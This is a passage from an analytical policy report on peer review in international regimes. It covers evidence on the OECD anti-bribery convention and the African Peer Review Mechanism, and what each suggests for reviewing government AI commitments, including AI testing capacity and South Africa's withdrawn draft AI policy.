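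The averages still show how common bribes were. Firms with the short list reported an average of 1.629 activities, and firms with the long list reported 1.882. Because the lists were assigned at random, the difference of 0.253 means that about 25 percent of firms had paid bribes.

The next step was to compare firms that entered Vietnam before 2010 with those that entered later. Jensen and Malesky used a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change over time in the group that a policy affects and subtracts the change in a group that it does not affect. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, what remains is the effect of the policy. The approximate shares of firms that paid a bribe to register were:

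| Firms from | Entered before 2010 | Entered from 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signatories** | 30% | 22% | −8 points |
| **Non-signatories** | 21% | 27% | +6 points |

The difference between the two changes is 14 points. Jensen and Malesky estimate it at 19.3 points after adjusting for industry, survey year and the characteristics of each firm. Most of that 19.3 comes from a 14.4-point rise in bribery by non-signatories' firms. Bribery by signatories' firms fell by only about 5 points, although Jensen and Malesky sometimes describe the whole difference as a drop of nearly 20 points in those firms' bribery.

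The fall came from firms whose home governments enforced the law. Jensen and Malesky separated signatories that had investigated or punished any foreign bribery in the previous year from those that had not. Bribery by firms from the enforcing countries fell by 22.5 points relative to non-signatories' firms, which implies an actual fall of about 8 points. It did not change among firms from the other signatories. Bribery by British firms, whose government had just passed the Bribery Act, fell from 45 percent to 24 percent, although the survey included relatively few of them.

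Jensen and Malesky argue that even without enforcement, the fear of appearing in a critical country report kept firms from joining the general rise in bribery. This part of their argument is weaker, because the estimate behind it is imprecise and shrinks from 13.9 points to 2.8 when they compare only firms from the same home country. However, Japanese and South Korean firms restrained themselves by about 21 points compared with Taiwanese and Singaporean ones, although neither Japan nor South Korea had much record of enforcement.

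The experiment also could not detect bribes paid through intermediaries. Both halves of the sample could report hiring a local law or consulting firm, which is a common way to pass on a bribe without appearing to know about it. A company that stopped bribing officials itself and had a consultant do it instead would therefore count as an improvement. Jensen and Malesky also looked at kickbacks on government contracts, where the sums are much larger, but found no robust evidence of a reduction. The best evidence that firms changed their conduct is therefore limited to direct payments to get through registration in one country.

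### Leakage

Jensen and Malesky had not expected bribery by non-signatories' firms to rise. One explanation is leakage, in which prohibited conduct moves to actors an agreement does not bind. In a later summary of their findings, they also suggested that bribery may have been rising generally in Vietnam, or that officials may have demanded more from the remaining firms to make up for lost income.

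In *"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes*, Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) formally modelled how leakage could happen. Suppose ten companies are willing to pay bribes for the same licence, and five of them stop because they fear prosecution at home. The licence is worth as much as before, but each of the other five now has a better chance of getting it, so a bribe that was too risky before may become worth paying. The effect should be largest among unproductive firms, which have little hope of winning honestly.

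Chapman and colleagues found evidence of leakage in Vietnam, and signs that firms from member countries had shifted to bribing through intermediaries. The second finding suggests that some of the apparent fall in bribery in the list experiment was concealment.

The Vietnamese data do not show whether bribery across all foreign firms rose or fell. Firms from signatories made up 59 percent of foreign investors in Vietnam. Given that share, overall bribery fell by about 2 points using the raw figures in the table, but rose by about 3 using the adjusted estimates. The Duke Center for International Development describes the rise among non-members' firms as large enough to offset the fall among members' firms, which is true only with the adjusted estimates.

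In *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*, Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026) looked for leakage worldwide. They collected 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery between 2000 and 2019, but used only the 658 that first emerged outside the company's home country. Including the other 787 would have made the countries that investigate their own companies most energetically look the most corrupt.

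They then compared countries that had entered Phase 3 with countries that had not, or that had never joined the convention. Six years after a country entered Phase 3, its annual number of bribery cases had fallen by about one relative to the comparison group, or 135 percent of the earlier average for the reviewed countries. No country can reduce its bribery by 135 percent, so the figure only makes sense as a change in the gap between the groups, to which a rise in bribery in the comparison group would also contribute.

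To separate compliance from leakage, Crippa and colleagues used trade data to estimate how strongly each country's firms competed with unreviewed rivals in each foreign market. They reasoned that where competition was low, unreviewed firms had no gap to fill, so any change must come from compliance. They assumed compliance was equally strong everywhere and attributed the rest of the change to leakage. The table gives their estimates as cases per year for every 10,000 pairs of home and host countries.

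| Competition with unreviewed firms | Change in the gap | Attributed to compliance | Attributed to leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| **Medium** | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| **High** | 20 | 7 | 13 |

On these figures, the convention increased bribery in the most competitive markets, because unreviewed firms added nearly two cases for every case that reviewed firms avoided.

The evidence for leakage depends heavily on the assumption of equal compliance. If the most competitive markets also started with the most bribery, firms that cut their bribes by the same proportion everywhere would produce the largest fall in those markets, even without leakage. In a separate test, Crippa and colleagues split the markets into two halves and found no significant effect in the less competitive half, where compliance should have been easiest to see. The counts in the January 2026 version are also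 inconsistent. An appendix attributes 666 cases to firms from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland over ten years, more than the 658 that the paper reports for all countries over twenty years.

Leakage is still plausible, though the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The United States became the first country to criminalise foreign bribery with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, and American companies then complained of losing business to foreign rivals. Their complaints were one reason the US government sought an international convention.

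### Was it the review?

Both statistical studies treat Phase 3 as the point when peer review became serious. The change in that phase was that examiners concentrated on whether states enforced their laws. Examiners had been visiting the reviewed countries since Phase 2, and the repeat review of Britain included three days in London in April 2008, so Jensen and Malesky are mistaken when they say that Phase 3 introduced these visits.

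Enforcement increased at that point. Crippa and colleagues count 259 enforcement cases by parties to the convention from 2005 to 2009, and 641 from 2010 to 2014. But prosecutors might have become more active for reasons other than the review, and firms might have responded to the prosecutors without knowing or caring about the review.

Enforcement by American prosecutors is the most obvious alternative explanation. They interpret their jurisdiction broadly and often pursue companies from other countries. Rose lists agreements they reached with six companies on one day in November 2010, including Panalpina, a Swiss freight company, and a Nigerian subsidiary of Shell. A European executive who read about those cases had good reason to stop paying bribes, whether or not the OECD was about to examine their government.

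Crippa and colleagues address this problem in three ways:

- They use the date on which each country entered Phase 3. Most did so between 2010 and 2014, so a single worldwide shock in 2010 should not produce the same pattern.
- They repeat the analysis with Phase 2 and find no effect. This suggests that visits alone did not change what firms did.
- They leave out the 231 cases that American authorities were the first to pursue against other countries' firms. The effect remains, from the fourth year after entry.

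The third test shows that American prosecutors did not distort the count of bribes, but it does not rule out that they deterred bribery. A firm that stopped bribing for fear of the Justice Department would also appear less often in other countries' investigations.

The dates are also a weakness because, according to Crippa and colleagues, the Working Group let countries into Phase 3 when it judged them ready. Countries that already took bribery more seriously may have entered earlier, though this is less likely because the two groups of countries followed similar trends before Phase 3. The results are similar when Crippa and colleagues compare only members that had entered with members still waiting, but they warn that the sample of 40 countries is too small to prove much.

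Together, the studies make it fairly likely that firms from countries that enforced the convention paid fewer direct bribes after 2010. They do not separate the effect of peer review from that of prosecution, and the Vietnamese results suggest that a review has little effect on firms unless prosecution follows. A reasonable guess is that the review helped by pushing some governments to prosecute, as it pushed Britain to legislate, and that much of the firms' fear of punishment came from American prosecutors.

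### The American retreat

If that is right, the convention depends heavily on one of its members. In February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act over concerns about American companies' competitiveness. The department resumed enforcement in June 2025 under narrower guidelines, which direct prosecutors to consider whether a bribe took business from identifiable American companies. This is hard to reconcile with Article 5. In the BAE case, by contrast, Britain claimed to be protecting its security rather than its exports.

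The pause also came when the Working Group had no regular evaluation of the United States under way, because it had already completed its Phase 4 review. The group can still question American delegates at its quarterly meetings or impose extra measures. But a warning about doing business with American companies would be much harder to carry out than the one about British companies in 2008, because so many banks and firms depend on the American market.

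Other members now have weaker reasons to enforce the law. A government that prosecutes its exporters while American rivals face less risk is in the position of the state that enforces alone in a prisoner's dilemma. Crippa and colleagues recommend bringing more countries into the convention and ensuring that all of them enforce it. More countries are already moving to join. Ukraine joined the group in December 2025 and has begun to accede to the convention itself, and Indonesia, Mauritius and Thailand applied to do the same that year. But none of these four was among the main non-signatory investors in Vietnam. Taiwan was, and its sovereignty dispute with China would make joining very difficult.

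The damage will be slow to appear in the OECD's figures, which come from the governments themselves. The figures stop at the end of 2024, before the pause, and bribery cases take years to complete, so American settlements may continue for a while even if prosecutors open few new investigations. If the totals eventually fall, the figures alone will not show whether companies are paying fewer bribes or prosecutors are pursuing fewer cases.

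Phase 4 is due to end in 2026, and the Working Group could design Phase 5 to rely less on what governments report. It could use the method of Crippa and colleagues and record where each case first came to light. The records would then show if a state's companies repeatedly appeared in other countries' investigations but never in its own, even if that state had reported nothing.

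## What the African review changed

The case for the APRM depends on three claims: its examiners diagnose a country's problems correctly, governments act on the diagnosis, and governance improves as a result. The diagnosis was good in two well-known cases, Kenya and South Africa. The evidence that governments acted on it is much weaker, and there is no convincing evidence that the reviews improved governance.

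### The warning to Kenya

A team led by Graça Machel of Mozambique visited Kenya in October 2005, at the height of a referendum campaign over a draft constitution. Voters rejected the draft in November by 57 percent to 43, and the president dismissed almost the entire cabinet. Because of this, the Panel of Eminent Persons sent three people back in April 2006 to reassess the country's politics.

The APRM's *Country Review Report of the Republic of Kenya* (2006) explained why those politics could turn violent. Most parties served ethnic or regional leaders, and land disputes dating from colonial rule remained unsettled. Clashes in 1992 had killed about 2,000 people. An official inquiry had implicated senior figures in the party then in power, but many of those it named had never been investigated or tried, and some still held high office.

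The examiners also listed the places most at risk in an election: the borderlands between particular ethnic groups, the parts of the Rift Valley where Kikuyu had settled, and the mixed areas of the Coast. The worst political violence of 1992 and 1997 had happened in the same places, so the examiners called some of the violence "predictable, and hence preventable". They urged the African Union to appoint a group of eminent persons to mediate in the constitutional dispute.

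However, a minister looking for reassurance could also have found it in the review. The reviewers called Kenya a "bastion of stability" compared with its neighbours, and repeated the phrase in their summary of the country's strengths. They also praised the electoral commission for running a referendum whose result neither side disputed.

The government replied in June 2006. It accepted most of the recommendations on conflict, but it wrote mainly about water, grazing land and cattle raids. It pointed to more than 3 billion shillings spent on wells, dams and pipelines in dry districts, and to extra security in West Pokot, Samburu and upper Marsabit. Its replies on conflict did not mention the borderlands where the examiners expected election violence.

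Kenya's presidential election of December 2007 ended in a dispute over the result, followed by violence and displacement on a scale new to the country. The South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA, 2011), which has followed the APRM since 2003, found that the review process was already losing momentum in Kenya before the election. Kofi Annan, who mediated for the African Union after the violence broke out, used the country report to guide his work, so it was more useful to him than it had been to the government before the crisis.

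The violence of the 1990s was already on the public record. The examiners' contribution was to say in an official African document that it could happen again, and where. The government had 18 months between the leaders' discussion of the report and the election, which was too little time to settle land claims but enough to prepare the police in the listed areas.

### The warning to South Africa

In January 2007 the Mail & Guardian's *Report attacks SA crime and corruption* (2007) described a draft of South Africa's review that criticised corruption, violent crime and xenophobia, and said critics were accusing the government of watering it down. The heads of state did not discuss the draft at their meeting that month. In *G Fraser-Moleketi on African Peer Review Mechanism Country Review Report*, Fraser-Moleketi (2007) gave the government's explanation that the rules allowed leaders to consider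 only a final report and that the draft still contained factual errors.

The warning about xenophobia remained. SAIIA's *Getting Back to Good Governance this Africa Day* quotes the examiners' view that an atmosphere of xenophobia "seems to be emerging", particularly against black people from other African countries. The examiners linked it to a belief that migrants were driving down the value of labour, and said the problem "should be nipped in the bud".

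President Thabo Mbeki, one of the APRM's founders, discussed the report with fellow leaders in Accra in July 2007. He welcomed it as positive, according to the South African government's *Presidency on African Peer Review Mechanism (APRM) Country Review Report* (2007). In December, the government released the 380-page volume at a routine cabinet briefing. It included a record of the leaders' discussion, in which Mbeki had called the finding on xenophobia "simply not true", according to the Mail & Guardian's *Mbeki critical of crime issues in APRM report* (2007). He had also disputed the crime statistics and called the finding on violent crime "a populist view".

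Five months later, in May 2008, attacks on foreigners began in Alexandra, a township in Johannesburg, and spread to seven of the country's nine provinces. Human Rights Watch's *South Africa* puts the death toll at 62, including 21 South Africans, and reports that some 40,000 foreigners left the country and another 50,000 remained displaced inside it. IOL's *Government in denial about xenophobia* gives a toll of at least 67.

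This warning was less specific than the Kenyan one. The examiners identified a growing hostility and its likely cause, but in the passages SAIIA quotes they did not predict mass violence or say where it might start. Ten months was also little time to change how people in poor townships felt about migrants. But Mbeki denied the problem rather than arguing that it was hard to solve or that he had too little time. A government that denies a problem has no reason to prepare for it, even with simple steps such as briefing the police.

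Two accurate warnings do not show how accurate the APRM is overall. Country reports run to hundreds of pages and cover dozens of problems, so some of their warnings will come true by chance, and people remember those. The examiners in Kenya also thought that discontented young people in the cities might be the country's biggest political risk. A fair test would count the crises that examiners missed and the warnings that never came true. Still, each warning concerned central features of its country's politics, and both governments would have done better to take the warnings seriously.

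### From warnings to Programmes of Action

A National Programme of Action can turn a review into reforms only if it includes the review's recommendations. Early research on the programmes found that the governments of South Africa and Rwanda had left out most of the recommendations made in their country reports.

Xenophobia in South Africa is an example. In 2011, three years after the killings, civil society monitors found that the Programme of Action had failed to address the problem. They gave the government their lowest rating on xenophobia and detected an "element of denialism" in its approach. The monitors, a joint project of SAIIA and two other organisations, published their findings in SAIIA's *Implementing the APRM* (2011). Lawyers for Human Rights describes the assessment in *South African Government gets lowest rating on xenophobia by APRM*.

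African leaders had been more generous. According to SAIIA (2010), an African Union summit commended the quality of South Africa's first progress report, and its chair, Ethiopia's Meles Zenawi, urged other states to follow the example. The South African government (2011) then produced a second report, covering January 2009 to September 2010. It had a separate section on xenophobia, but the monitors thought the report was rushed because it repeated parts of the text by mistake. Although the leaders and the monitors were judging different reports, the contrast suggests that a government can earn praise from its peers for reporting well, which is much easier than solving the problem.

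Civil society groups and the UN refugee agency did useful work outside the programme by setting up a working group to give early warning of attacks on foreigners. The group cooperated closely with the South African police. A government that accepted the examiners' finding might have organised something similar in 2007.

In Kenya, an independent council of 33 members had run the national side of the review, but its term was ending just as the country began to carry out the recommendations. SAIIA found that neither the government nor civil society championed the programme. The government neither set up lasting arrangements to monitor the programme nor made it part of Vision 2030, its new development plan. Officials prepared progress reports, but the APRM was slow to review them. Members are supposed to report every year, yet in January 2026 SAIIA's *Kenya*, a page that tracks the country's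 reviews, still listed only one published progress report.

Kenya's written reply to its examiners shows how hard it would be to count the reforms that a review produced. The government agreed with many recommendations by pointing to work it had already begun:

- The examiners wanted a law against parties based on ethnicity or religion, and the government had drafted one.
- They wanted a law on HIV and AIDS, and a bill was waiting for debate in parliament.
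- They wanted a national land policy, and the government had completed a draft.
- They wanted a programme for young people, and the government had created a youth ministry at the end of 2005.

If all four reforms had followed, anyone counting completed recommendations would have credited the APRM with four successes, although it may only have sped them up. The same problem arose with the British Bribery Act. The reviewed government also rejected some recommendations, including one to put judges on performance contracts, because lawyers it consulted thought this would be counterproductive.

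New laws may also have been the wrong remedy. The examiners thought poor implementation of existing policy was perhaps the greatest challenge to Kenya's democracy. They cited figures showing that the government had completed as few as 3 percent of its major development projects in 2000. A government with that record could accept every recommendation in good faith and still change very little.

Kenya's largest reform was the constitution that voters approved in 2010. It dealt with two issues the examiners had described as unresolved: the president's powers and devolution to the regions. But the review was at most one of several influences. Kenyans had been trying to replace the old constitution since 1993, and the violence after the 2007 election is a more obvious reason why they finally succeeded.

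Gruzd gave a more favourable account in 2014, crediting the APRM with changes in law and policy, stronger institutions and closer scrutiny of how governments carried out their plans. In 2009, Gruzd had found too little evidence that peer pressure was working and had warned against crediting the APRM with every improvement. Both judgements could be right, because domestic groups can use a country report to demand reforms that a government then adopts without any pressure from other presidents. But Gruzd describes the reforms only in general terms, and establishing the APRM's part in any of them would require a detailed history like that of the Bribery Act.

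### What second reviews found

A second review should show whether a country has improved since its first. In January 2017, Kenya became the first member to complete a second review, more than ten years after its first. In the foreword to the APRM's *Second Country Review Report of the Republic of Kenya* (2017), President Uhuru Kenyatta claimed "tremendous progress" in all four areas of assessment. Kenyatta led the country under review and was also chairing the Forum of heads of state at the time, so his claim needs independent support.

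South Africa waited even longer for its second review. The APRM's *South Africa Second-Generation Country Review Report* (2024) records three progress reports after the 2007 review, the last in 2014, and no second review mission until December 2021, when a team of 19 from 14 African countries spent two weeks there. Although South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, was chairing the Forum in this period, the examiners again listed xenophobia as a concern in the report, which reached the heads of state in February 2022.

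The examiners deserve credit for repeating an unwelcome finding about the country whose president led the organisation. The repeated finding is fairly clear evidence that the first review had not solved the problem. It is hard to be more exact, because in the more than 14 years between the reviews South Africa had changed presidents several times and been through a pandemic. The Working Group, by contrast, asks after two years what a state has done about each recommendation, when the officials responsible may still be in their jobs.

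### Do members govern better?

Rubidge (2023), in *Africa's Governance Trajectory*, used the Ibrahim Index of African Governance to compare members of the African Peer Review Mechanism (APRM) with other African countries. The index scores 54 countries and sorts them into six categories by how their scores changed over ten years, here 2012 to 2021. The best category, "increasing improvement", contained 33.3 percent of members and 8.3 percent of non-members. Rubidge concluded that members were more likely to practise good governance, but warned that well-governed states might also be more likely to join.

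The percentages imply small numbers of countries, which the table gives alongside them.

| Status | Share in the best category | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-members** | 8.3% | 1 of 12 |
| **All members** | 33.3% | 14 of 42 |
| **Members with no review** | 53.3% | 8 of 15 |
| **Members with one review** | 17.6% | 3 of 17 |
| **Members with two reviews** | 25% | 1 of 4 |
| **Members with a targeted review only** | 25% | 1 of 4 |

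Kenya, the only country in its category, had undergone two full reviews and a targeted one. It was not among the fastest improvers. The categories add up to one fewer than the total number of members, so the counts are approximate.

Members that had never undergone a review did best. More than half of them were in the top category, compared with about a fifth of those that had undergone any kind of review. None of the unreviewed members was deteriorating, but five of the 17 with one review were in the worst category. An earlier SAIIA study of 52 countries had also found that members did better than non-members, but that undergoing a review made no marked difference. If reviews improved governance, reviewed members should have done better than unreviewed ones.

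The gap between members and non-members is not very reliable either. If the 15 fastest improvers were spread at random among the 54 countries, the 12 non-members would include at most one of them about 8 percent of the time. Also, the APRM had 33 members at the end of 2013 and 43 by May 2023, so at least ten joined after the ten-year period began, and some of their improvement may have come before they joined.

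The index category also describes the direction of change, not how well a country is governed. Ethiopia and Sudan were among the reviewed members with accelerating improvement. Mauritius was in the worst category, although the Economist Intelligence Unit rated it the only full democracy in the region. A country with a very low score has more room to improve than one near the top.

Self-selection could produce the whole gap even if the APRM had no effect. Suppose 30 of the 54 governments already intend to reform. Half of these reformers improve quickly, whether they join or not, and none of the other 24 governments do. Reformers are also more eager to join, because they expect a good report or want help with their plans.

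| | Join the APRM | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments intending to reform** | 28, of which 14 improve | 2, of which 1 improves |
| **Other governments** | 14, of which none improve | 10, of which none improve |
| **Share that improves** | 14 of 42, or 33% | 1 of 12, or 8% |

These invented figures reproduce Rubidge's percentages exactly. In the example, joining has no effect, since half of the reformers improve whether or not they join. The members look better only because two-thirds of them were going to reform anyway, compared with a sixth of the non-members.

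Self-selection could also make reviews look worse than they are. In practice, governments choose when the examiners come, and some may invite them because the country is in difficulty. The poor results of reviewed members are therefore not evidence that reviews do harm. A better study would compare each country before and after its review with similar countries still waiting for theirs, as Crippa and colleagues did for the anti-bribery convention. Even then, the two groups would differ if the waiting countries had chosen to wait. A voluntary review of AI commitments would have the same problem, because the first governments to join would probably be those already supervising their developers.

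Continent-wide trends do not settle whether the APRM improved governance. Rubidge found that Africa's average scores on five of the World Bank's six governance measures had fallen since 1996. The largest fall, in political stability, was 0.18 points on a scale from about −2.5 to 2.5. The score for voice and accountability, which covers citizens' ability to take part in politics, rose by 0.08. Rubidge suggests that African Union mechanisms may have helped citizens join the discussion. That is possible, but such a small change could have many causes, and the other scores might have fallen further without the APRM.

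### What citizens gained

The best argument for the APRM is that it opened a discussion many governments had avoided. Under the Organisation of African Unity, which the African Union replaced in 2002, leaders treated one another's internal affairs as off limits. By 2009, Gruzd points out, states with three-quarters of Africa's population had agreed to let others examine how they governed. Gruzd was sceptical about peer pressure at the time but had no doubt that the reviews had made more room for political debate.

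In the Kenyan review, four local research institutes ran a national sample survey, focus groups and panels of experts, and the visiting examiners attended public meetings in seven of the eight provinces. People from marginalised regions told the examiners about neglect, abuse by the security forces and contempt from politicians. The government then had to answer these complaints in writing, and many of the people who made them would otherwise have had little chance of a reply from the cabinet.

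Country reports also give activists something official to quote. The groups that criticised South Africa over xenophobia in 2011 could hold the government to a finding from the review. The finding was harder to dismiss as foreign interference because Africans had made it, in a process that South Africa's own president had helped to design. Gruzd adds that the reviews gave the continent a common vocabulary for discussing governance.

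An exchange at the APRM's anniversary meeting in 2017 suggests that the norm had spread but still had limits. Adebajo recalls in *Prof Adebajo on 'Thabo Mbeki's Xenophobia Denialism'* that Mbeki criticised Kenya for ignoring the warning about its 2007 election. Asked about the warning to South Africa, Mbeki again denied that South Africans attacked other Africans because of their nationality. Zambia's high commissioner then publicly rebuked the former president. Such open criticism would have been unusual in the old organisation, but it came ten years after the report and did not change Mbeki's mind.

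Much of the evidence for these benefits comes from SAIIA, whose APRM programme aimed both to study the mechanism and to improve it. Its researchers know the process unusually well and have often criticised it, but they have reasons to want it to continue. The benefits are still believable because they require less of governments than the other claimed benefits do. A government only has to let people speak and publish the result, and can ignore most of what they say.

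### Decline and revival

The APRM lost momentum in its second decade. It had completed 17 reviews by the end of 2013, but Kenya's second country report, in January 2017, was only the 20th in the series. Some of the presidents who created the mechanism had left office, including Mbeki in 2008. Gruzd had already described rivalry with other African Union bodies, strained administration and meetings of heads of state that ran short of time. In 2014 Gruzd advised the APRM, among other things, to restore commitment and confidence, strengthen the secretariat and make sure that leaders debated the reports.

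The revival began around the time of Kenya's second review, when reviews became more frequent and the African Union widened the APRM's mandate. Membership rose from 36 in early 2017 to 45 in 2026. South Africa's second review went ahead during the pandemic, and the APRM published the report.

In 2026 the APRM is active, but much of its work, such as targeted reviews and conflict warning, is separate from the full country reviews that African leaders founded it to conduct. Membership is a poor measure of how well it works, since about 15 of the 43 members in 2023 had never been through a review of any kind, including Angola and Cameroon, which had both joined by 2004.

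## Unequal capacity among reviewers and reviewed states

Many APRM members have never undergone a review, partly because of a shortage of money and of people who can do the work. A review of AI commitments would need specialists who are even harder to find.

A lack of capacity can weaken a review in three ways, which call for different remedies:

- A state may be unable to carry out its commitment, for example because its regulator has no engineers. It needs money, training and time, or a commitment it can afford.
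- A state may have kept its promise but be unable to document this, because nobody kept records or had time for the questionnaire. It needs shorter forms and help with record-keeping.
- The examiners may be unable to judge the evidence. Helping the reviewed state makes no difference to this, and the review needs better examiners.

Examiners who mistake missing records for inaction will recommend reforms that the state has already made. Governments also have an incentive to claim they lack money when they are unwilling to act. A rough test of this claim is whether the state has done the cheap parts of what it promised. For example, a government that cannot afford investigators can still pass the law they would enforce.

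### What African reviews cost

In 2004 the APRM set a minimum subscription of $100,000 a year for each member, to pay for its continental bodies. By the end of 2011, according to Gruzd, members had paid about $26.4 million. Of this, $16.2 million came from special contributions by Algeria, Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, and South Africa alone gave almost $8.1 million. The remaining $10.2 million equals 102 annual subscriptions, or about 13 a year, although the APRM had 30 members by 2011. Membership was smaller at first, but many governments were probably paying late or not at all. The Stimson Center's *Can the African Peer Review Mechanism Effectively Govern Cybersecurity and Accountability?* (2024) reports that unpaid contributions left the APRM's trust fund empty.

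The national part of a review costs another $1 million to $3 million, equal to 10 to 30 years of subscriptions. By 2014, foreign donors had helped substantially with every self-assessment except those of Algeria, Nigeria and South Africa. They had also provided 36 percent of the APRM's central funding, mostly through a fund run by the UN Development Programme. Donors could not earmark money in this fund for particular activities, so it gave them little control over the central bodies. But some governments questioned the motives of donors when those donors also paid for civil society groups to take part.

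Relying on a few rich members was risky for the African Peer Review Mechanism (APRM), and Gruzd warned that it could suffer if South Africa or Nigeria lost interest. The African Union reduced that risk in 2019, when it first included the APRM in its budget, as Semela notes.

The Stimson Center blames the small number of second reviews on a lack of funds and an overstretched secretariat. This can't be the whole explanation, because South Africa was the largest contributor, managed its first self-assessment without substantial donor help and still waited more than 14 years for its second review.

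Many governments also struggled to document what they had done. The APRM originally allowed six to nine months for a self-assessment, but governments could not meet that deadline once they had to consult the public and raise money. Each country has a small national secretariat for this work, but Gruzd found that participation fell sharply after the self-assessment, just when someone needed to record the results. Semela adds that many countries' reporting structures were weak.

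The National Programmes of Action were weaker as a result. Gruzd cites research on Ghana, Rwanda, Uganda and Benin in which existing programmes, not clearly labelled as such, made up 30 to 70 percent of the plans. An earlier study of Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda found the plans' projects hard to locate in national budgets. A government in that position cannot show what it did in response to a review, even if it acted in good faith. Giving each project its own budget code might have solved much of the problem cheaply.

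The APRM's continental secretariat, which had gone more than seven years without a permanent chief executive, conceded in 2016 that it could not independently check the plans against the reviews' recommendations.

### Review fatigue at the OECD

The Working Group's members are much richer, but they are short of time. In June 2026 it consulted lawyers, companies, academics and civil society groups about the design of Phase 5. *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle* (Bonucci and Daniel, 2026) reports that budgets were tight and several parties were tired of overlapping reviews by different international bodies. A justice ministry may have to answer similar questions for the OECD, the UN and the Financial Action Task Force, and only a few of its officials may know the answers. It would help them if the review bodies coordinated their calendars and accepted one another's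 questionnaires, whereas training would not help them much.

Bonucci and Daniel favour cheap adjustments over new institutions. They propose that bar associations, anti-corruption groups and academic networks each name a contact who would send the Secretariat evidence in a common format at fixed points in the cycle. The group would then rely less on governments' own statistics, but the Secretariat would have more to read.

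Respondents to Jongen's survey gave the Working Group a weak rating for technical assistance. The group can tolerate this weakness because most of its members can afford prosecutors. Its main sanctions, such as repeat reviews and visits to ministers, are suited to states that could do better if they chose to. But a worldwide review of AI commitments would include many states that lack the capacity to improve. In those states, a repeat review would take up the time of the few officials able to do the work.

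### Which governments can test frontier AI

The main international network of AI safety institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Kenya is the only African member. China is not a member, although the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has its own safety benchmark.

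The British institute is among the best equipped. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that it has priority access to national supercomputers. Its first report on trends in frontier AI, published in December 2025, drew on research on more than 30 systems. It has also tested some models before their release, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that companies grant access for such testing voluntarily and can withdraw it.

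The EU's AI Office has legal powers under the AI Act but no clear plan for getting the computing power it needs for evaluations. Renting it from commercial cloud providers could be a security risk, because the tests may involve powerful models and sensitive data. Low pay also makes it harder to hire technical staff. *Regulating AI Agents* puts starting salaries for policy staff at the British institute at $49,000 to $74,000, slightly below the AI Office's, and finds that both bodies pay far less than leading AI companies.

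The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 40 percent had relatively stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits. About a quarter had them for reporting AI incidents, and about a fifth for controlling how developers and users deploy AI. On these figures, at most nine of the 24 could readily supply examiners experienced in testing models, about six could document incidents reliably, and about five could control deployment.

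The global figures are probably lower, because 13 of the 24 countries were high-income. The assessment may also underrate some governments. It relied on what they had published, so a country with poor records could look like one that had done nothing.

### What the institutes have tested together

The network has published three joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, an exercise on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one in July 2025 on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined every member's role in all three and found no later exercise.

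In the third exercise, Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. In Singapore's part, two models acted as agents in nine languages, two others graded them, and human annotators then assessed the results. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the main purpose was to learn how to run such tests rather than to establish how safe the models were.

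In each exercise, the institutes in charge ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Some others also ran tests. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), the AI Office was one of three members that ran tests for cybersecurity. But Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any exercise.

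Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise and were credited as co-authors. Another institute then ran those tasks and scored them with its own tools. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyans were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili but had little control over the grading. Poverty cannot fully explain this division of labour, since Canada had a similar role, and either country may have chosen to specialise.

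The joint tests are useful practice for examiners, but they assessed models, whereas a peer review would assess how well governments supervise developers. The network's more recent work on common methods is closer to what examiners need. In 2026 the network completed its first guide to best practice, and the French institute published advice for evaluators with limited resources. The institute recommends first identifying the decision a test will inform, then starting with simple tests to see whether further testing is worthwhile.

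### AI governance in Africa

African countries averaged 21.79 out of 100 on the Global Index on Responsible AI 2026, compared with about 35 worldwide. Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) reports that nearly 80 percent of the indicators for Africa had no legal framework and fewer than 5 percent had a fully binding one. According to Financial Nigeria, six of the 39 African countries in the index scored above the world average: Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria.

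The index attributes the gaps between countries to differences in administrative, technical and financial capacity rather than ambition. This is plausible for supervision, which requires specialists, but less convincing for missing laws, because a short statute takes few resources to pass and some governments may have more urgent problems. The index also covers subjects such as labour and inclusion, so a country with a low score might still meet its duties under an AI safety agreement.

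Weak follow-through is common elsewhere too. The EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that the index found evidence of implementation in only 55 percent of the cases worldwide where a framework was active.

South Africa's draft national AI policy shows how easily a policy document can mislead a reviewer. The cabinet approved the draft for public comment, and the government published it on 10 April 2026. Sixteen days later the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it because its reference list contained fictitious sources. He said this was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the policy's credibility (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). He later admitted that nobody had scrutinised the bibliography (Whitehead, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, 2026). A new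 draft is due before the cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that (van Rooyen, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, 2026).

In mid-April, an examiner who checked only whether South Africa had a draft AI policy would have given it credit, despite the draft's faulty references. Any careful official could have looked up the references without expertise in AI. Another reader might have prevented the failure, though money for computers would not have. Publishing the draft for comment at least meant that the government had to withdraw it before it became policy.

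### Pooled examiners

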